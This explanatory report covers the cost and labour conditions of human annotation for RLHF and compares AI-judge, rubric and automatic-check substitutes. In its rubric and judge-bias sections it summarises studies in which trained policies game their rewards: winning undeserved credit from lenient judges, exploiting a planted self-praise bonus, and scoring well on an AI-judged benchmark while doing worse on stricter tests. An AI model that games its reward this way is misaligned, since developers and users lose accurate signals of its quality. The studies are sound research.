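The work is insecure even when it pays more. Katya's project stopped without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. She had been counting on the money to rent a flat. Mercor then offered her another job, with an introductory meeting on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She also had to install monitoring software on her computer. Others do well for a time, and one playwright told Dzieza about earning $10,000 a month.

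Some annotators also have to read violent or abusive material so that a model can learn to refuse it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that workers have limited or no access to mental health benefits, and only 23% of those they surveyed had health insurance from their employer.

The companies describe the work differently. Mercor promotes its average pay and the freedom to work from home, and Foody presents it as a new category of work in which people get paid for what they know. His statement does not discuss cancelled projects or unpaid time. *Feeding the machine* reports that workers have sued both Scale AI and Surge AI in California, alleging that the companies misclassified them and left wages unpaid.

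These conditions can also lower the quality of the labels. In the union survey, 87% of workers said they were regularly given tasks they had not been properly trained for. More than half of those whose tasks had an expected completion time felt it was often too short to do the work accurately.

### Is cost really the bottleneck?

For the largest developers, human annotation is cheap compared with computing. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which cites the company's filing for a stock market listing. Mercor's revenue from all model developers in the same six months was about $559 million, or 6% of Anthropic's spending. The $34.8 million estimate for specialist comparisons over three models would be 0.4% of it.

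Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* estimates outside spending on data for AI at about $9.3 billion for all of 2026. This is close to what Anthropic spent on computing in six months, although the estimate covers much more than RLHF. Anthropic's figure probably includes the cost of running its models for customers, so annotation would be a larger share if only training costs were counted.

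Developers are also willing to spend heavily on data they think will work. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on practice environments.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that such spending makes sense. In its example, a model attempts each task 64 times and uses 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens. Each attempt costs $7.50, so the task costs $480 in computing for one training run and $2,400 for five. A developer who saves a few hundred dollars by using a badly designed task would waste far more on computing.

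Mechanize sells training tasks. Its conclusion also depends on the attempts being long. If an attempt cost $1, computing for five runs would cost $320, less than the $516 for an expert's four-hour task. Human work is therefore a minor cost for long agent tasks but can be the main cost for short ones.

Recruiting more qualified people is harder than increasing the budget. The specialist set in the estimate needs 180,000 half-hour labels, or 90,000 hours of work. If each expert works about 11 hours a week, as the figures for Mercor's contractors suggest, finishing in six weeks would take about 1,400 people. A company may find that many lawyers, but it would struggle to find that many specialists in a narrow branch of physics. Even with enough people, labels take weeks to arrive, while a policy in training produces thousands of new answers that need scores immediately.

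Cost is a much more serious obstacle for a university group. Lambert estimates that Tülu 3 cost more than $1 million, according to *RL Environments*, although the project bought no human data. One small contract for preference data could have added nearly 50% to that. Lambert says that many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or a downloaded reward model instead. Price can't be the only reason, because Amazon, which could afford new annotation, also commissioned none for Rufus-Air.

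A university can use public comparisons, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, without paying annotators. But those comparisons rank answers from other models, so they may reveal little about the faults of the model the university is training. If the university buys its own data, it may not be able to release the results openly, because the standard terms of many contracts forbid it. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have published all of their human preference data and their methods for collecting it.

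## Replacing human labels with AI labels and written criteria

A human label records a judgement about which answer is better. It also provides expertise that the developer may lack if the annotator is a doctor or a programmer, and it gives somebody outside the development team a say in how the model will behave. A substitute can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, so a lower price per label isn't enough to show that it can replace people.

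Developers can have a language model compare answers or grade each one against written criteria, or they can have a program check the result. Many combine these methods with human labels, but Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

### Comparisons by a language model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on a language model's judgements. Anthropic introduced an early and influential version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Its developers wrote a list of principles. The model answered prompts, criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it, and was then fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. It also compared pairs of answers under the principles, and its choices helped to train a reward model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal,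 2025) describes the method as particularly effective for harmlessness. But the reward model also learned from human preferences, so the project didn't show how well AI labels would work alone.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran that test. To label two summaries of a Reddit post, they gave a language model the post, the summaries and a description of a good summary. After the model wrote out its reasoning, they recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the better summary. They repeated this with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results. For example, a summary that got 0.8 when it came first and 0.6 when it came second was labeled 0.7.

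Language models can favour an option because of its position, which is why the swap matters. The largest labeller tested, PaLM 2 L, picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, so its verdicts on those pairs depended on the order. The smallest, PaLM 2 XS, did so for 56%.

People still shaped these labels. Someone had to write that a good summary is coherent, accurate and complete. The team also tried several prompts for each task and kept the one whose labels best matched existing human labels on a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, a choice that required having human labels already.

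### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small model with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. One version's reward model learned from human labels and the other's from PaLM 2 L's. Human evaluators then ranked the answers, with three people judging each set:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels beat the fine-tuned starting model | 71% | 63% |
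| Human labels beat the fine-tuned starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels was statistically significant. On prompts that invited harmful answers, evaluators rated 88% of the model's answers harmless after it was trained on AI labels, 76% after it was trained on human labels and 64% before either kind of training.

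The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% compared with 79.3% on summaries), yet the resulting policies performed about equally well. This may be partly because a reward model trained on people's labels also learns those people's quirks, which help it predict their other labels but don't lead to better summaries.

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost at $0.06 per AI label and $0.67 per human label, at 2023 prices. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a wider gap, with AI labels costing ¥0.32 for a prompt with nine answers and three annotators costing ¥6.3 to judge a single pair. Its labeller, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. Current models are far better at mathematics, so that weakness is out of date. But the pattern matters for developers, because human labels are also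 most expensive for the hardest questions.

In one version without a separate reward model, a language model graded each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. In the dialogue task, the grader was the same model as the policy's starting point, so it had no extra knowledge to contribute. Evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the fine-tuned baseline 66% of the time. This improvement fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation that judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one. A model can improve by applying knowledge it already has, but this gives it no new medical or legal knowledge.

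These experiments used short summaries and ordinary conversations, which typical annotators can judge fairly well. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues think that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard.

### People for the difficult comparisons

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels only where a language model has probably mislabeled a pair of answers. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels. If the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice well above the other answer, the label fits a pattern in the rest of the data, and the method keeps it. A small or negative gap makes the label suspect. The method reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the reward model, people relabel the next most doubtful ones, and the reward model trains again.

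The team trained policies with DPO on the resulting labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model. People had labelled 6% of the HH-RLHF conversations and 7% of the Reddit summaries:

| Labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
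| GPT-4o plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

At Lee and colleagues' prices, labelling 100 pairs this way would cost about $11, compared with $67 if people labelled them all. The saving would be smaller if people take longer to judge doubtful pairs. Without any human corrections, the reward model's accuracy stayed at around 75% after five rounds of retraining.

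The labels that Xu and colleagues treated as correct were probably cleaner than ordinary annotation, so real annotators might correct GPT-4o less reliably. Their final reward model matched 91.8% of the labels in the HH-RLHF test set, whereas Lee and colleagues' reward models, trained on human labels from the same source, matched 76% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. No model can predict careless mistakes, so the higher match rate suggests that Xu and colleagues' labels contained fewer of them.

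The method can also miss consistent errors. If GPT-4o always favours confident answers, the reward model learns the same bias and its scores match the affected labels, so few of them reach a person. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the labels that look safe, but fewer than one in a thousand.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that filtering existing data helped much more when people did it than when language models did. They added a batch of public comparisons to a reward model's training set and tested several ways of filtering the batch. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. When the language models' prompt included similar pairs that people had already labelled, their filtering raised the score by another 0.9 points.

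This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, but they had a different task, which was to replace human labels with AI labels. Much of the public data that Liu and colleagues started with already had labels from language models, so more AI labels could add little.

Much of the value of the human labels came from checking rather than unaided judgement, and models can increasingly do that checking too. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Annotators who also saw AI-written notes on what a good answer needed raised it by 1.1 points, and those who followed a full checking procedure, including search engines and AI assistants, raised it by 3.2. The team still counted these as human labels because a person made the final decision.

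A developer who downloads a reward model, as Amazon did for Rufus-Air, avoids new annotation but still relies on the human or AI labels that model was trained on.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with several smaller ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 units, but the recommended dose is only about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous.

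A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose one answer does the calculation carefully but recommends all 780 units, and another recommends 150 and explains the danger but shows no working. With the weights that the team used in training, they would score as follows:

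| Criterion | Weight | Recommends 780 | Recommends 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | 0.7 | Half | No |
| Explains what the base deficit means | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
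| Reward | 5.3 in total | 0.38 or 0.51 | 0.49 |

The dangerous answer meets only half of the fourth criterion. The safe answer wins by 0.49 to 0.38 if a strict judge gives no credit for this, but the dangerous answer wins with 0.51 if a lenient judge gives full credit. A developer can use the rubric to see how each criterion affected the score, but the score is still a single number, so neat working can make up for a dose five times too high. A rule that gave no reward to any answer with an unsafe dose would prevent this, but whoever wrote the rubric would have to think of including it.

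Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge gives an overall grade | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
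| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model could therefore write rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own if it had a good reference answer to work from. The expertise then came from the reference answer instead of the labels, which is an efficient use of an expert's time. The team's medical dataset has 20,166 prompts, and the policy writes 16 answers to each, so one pass through the data requires more than 320,000 gradings, too many for any panel of doctors.

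Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to grade the finished models in their main tests, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's grading preferences. A smaller improvement on multiple-choice science questions, where those preferences don't affect the score, suggests that they don't explain all of the gain.

### Points without better answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers later measured how much of a rubric reward reflects real answer quality. They trained policies on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regrade the answers.

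At regular intervals, the team examined the criteria for which the policy had just started receiving credit. On medical questions, the share of this new credit that all three regraders rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The most common error was giving credit when an answer met only one part of a criterion, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example.

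A stronger judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

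A possible reason for this result is that about 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention but hard to anticipate every way it could be bloated or subtly wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The judges who preferred the original answers were also language models, so the experiment shows that two kinds of AI verdict conflict but doesn't directly measure what patients or doctors would prefer.

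One proposed remedy, *RubricArmor* (2026), repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Another, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the policy never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. It also has a stronger judge from another model family regrade answers every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. This check misses exploitation of weaknesses that both judges share.

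### Biases of AI judges

Language models learn from human writing and often from human preferences, so they can repeat human biases. The clearest case in Lee and colleagues' experiment is length, which AI labels encouraged just as much as human labels did. Summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels. Adjusting for length lowered each trained model's win rate against the starting model by 12 percentage points.

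AI judges may also favour their own style. A 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery and others found that language models scored their own text above text that people considered equally good. A developer who uses the same model, or two models from the same family, as policy and judge may reinforce existing habits without improving the answers.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight experiments. Training without a bonus raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

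The policy found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. If this holds for natural biases, the most worrying are those that favor features common in good answers, such as thoroughness. The experiment gives little evidence of how strong natural biases are, because the researchers chose the size of the bonus.

An AI-judged benchmark can miss the damage. After training on instruction-following prompts, the self-praising model scored much lower than the cleanly trained one on a strict test of following instructions (23.7 versus 33.3). But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the winner (10.5 versus 8.5). Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's habits happened to suit the benchmark's judge.

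### Agreement between judges

Developers often use several AI judges to guard against one model's mistakes. Like an ensemble of reward models or a panel of annotators, the judges can't correct a mistake they all make.

Results from Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that models share some errors. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of faults was almost identical. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B matched the majority verdict of the three frontier models on 92% to 93% of criteria. The frontier models' agreement with human experts was only about 80 out of 100, roughly the same as agreement among experts. That score is a different statistic from the percentages, so the comparison doesn't prove that models agree with one another more than people do, but it gives developers a reason to test for this before treating agreement as accuracy.

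Asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 labels from PaLM 2 L, each based on separately sampled reasoning, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%.

### What AI judges do better

Annotators tire and change their minds, whereas a judge model with fixed settings usually gives similar verdicts on the same answer. This consistency helps when the verdicts are right, but it makes wrong verdicts more harmful because a policy can earn reward for the same mistake every time.

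A stronger advantage is that developers can inspect written criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues discovered the imbalance in their rubrics by sorting 12,956 criteria into categories. Nobody could have inspected the InstructGPT contractors' choices in the same way to learn how much weight they gave to completeness. Once a developer finds a fault in a rubric, a judge can regrade every stored answer within hours, whereas changing the instructions for annotators means paying for new labels.

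AI judges also improve as models do. In Lee and colleagues' tests, agreement with human labels rose from 62.7% with the smallest labeller to 78.0% with the largest, and today's models are much stronger. The policies they judge improve too, which offsets some of the gain. Even a capable judge cannot give points for a quality that the rubric omits.

### Automatic checks

Verifiable rewards don't need a judge model, because a program runs tests or compares the answer with a known one. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this amounts to a rubric with a single criterion.

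People write the tests and reference answers, or at least choose the models that write them, so human oversights become part of the reward. For example, a program that passes three easy tests may still be wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that a correct final answer does not show how good the reasoning was. It describes work that combines rewards for correct answers with rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions.

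Programs can check only part of many requests. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the letters but not whether the poem is good. Developers can use such a rule to make preference pairs without an annotator, by generating one poem with the rule in the prompt and one without it, then labelling the first as preferred. In Lambert's example, the poem written without the rule was also worse as a poem, but this isn't guaranteed.

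Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, divide the work accordingly. Before training, one language model writes a rubric for each prompt and another turns explicit rules about length, counts, format or required words into code. During training, the reward combines the rubric score $s_r$, the share of code checks passed $s_c$, and a judge's overall grade $s_g$:

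$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the overall grade. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. A dull goldfish poem that follows the rule might score 0.5 on the rubric, 1 on the code check and 0.4 overall, for a reward of 0.63. A lovely poem that breaks the rule might score 0.8, 0 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.57. Whether the dull poem should win is a matter of preference, and here the formula decides it.

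The method uses no human preference labels or reference answers. With a 35-billion-parameter judge, it scored 85.1 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward picks the better answer. The same judge without the rubrics and code checks scored 80.0, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, built with human checking, scored 84.1. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, the Skywork model led 92.8 to 91.1. Written criteria can therefore compete with a strong reward model trained on human-checked comparisons, although Weng and colleagues needed a larger judge and had the rubrics written by GPT-5, whose training may have included a great deal of human feedback.

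### Which criticisms remain

The substitutes answer different complaints about RLHF, and each brings problems of its own:

| Substitute | Removes or reduces | Keeps | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comparisons | Most of the cost and delay of labelling, and annotators' tiredness | One score per answer, over-optimization and a bias towards length | A preference for the judge's own style, and errors that several judges may share |
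| Rubric grading | The hidden weighting of qualities, and repeated payment for expert labels | One score per answer, and rewards that a policy can exploit | Gaps in the criteria, and a judge that must run throughout training |
| Automatic checks | The learned reward model, and annotators' errors of judgement | The difficulties of reinforcement learning, and rewards that a policy can exploit | Tests that may be incomplete, and no coverage of qualities that a program can't check |

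Replacing human comparisons with AI comparisons doesn't simplify the pipeline if the developer still trains a reward model on them. Lee and colleagues tested a version without a reward model, in which the AI judge grades answers directly. Evaluators preferred its summaries 60% of the time over those from a version with a reward model trained on the same judge's comparisons. Direct grading also avoids the problem of a reward model becoming less accurate as the policy changes, but the developer has to run the judge on every new answer.

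### Who gets a say

None of these substitutes gives the people who will use the model a say in how it behaves. Liu, Shi and Sun describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI system does. A label of 0.6 records only how strongly the AI system favoured one answer. It doesn't show that 40% of people would disagree, or how much they would mind.

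The people who write the principles and rubrics decide what counts as a good response, and there may be even fewer of them than InstructGPT's 40 contractors. The advantage of written rules is that other people can read them. A patients' group could object to a rule about medical disclaimers before training starts, but could hardly object to tens of thousands of separate rankings. This only works if developers publish the rules and are willing to change them.

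A small number of human labels could also be used to check the judge. Liu, Shi and Sun describe recent research on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a few good human ones. A developer could ask people from each of ten user groups to compare about 385 pairs of answers, enough to estimate how often the judge agrees with each group to within about five percentage points. At the earlier estimate of $1.125 per general label, this would cost about $4,300. The developer could then see whether the judge matches some groups' preferences much better than others', but someone would still have to decide how to respond.
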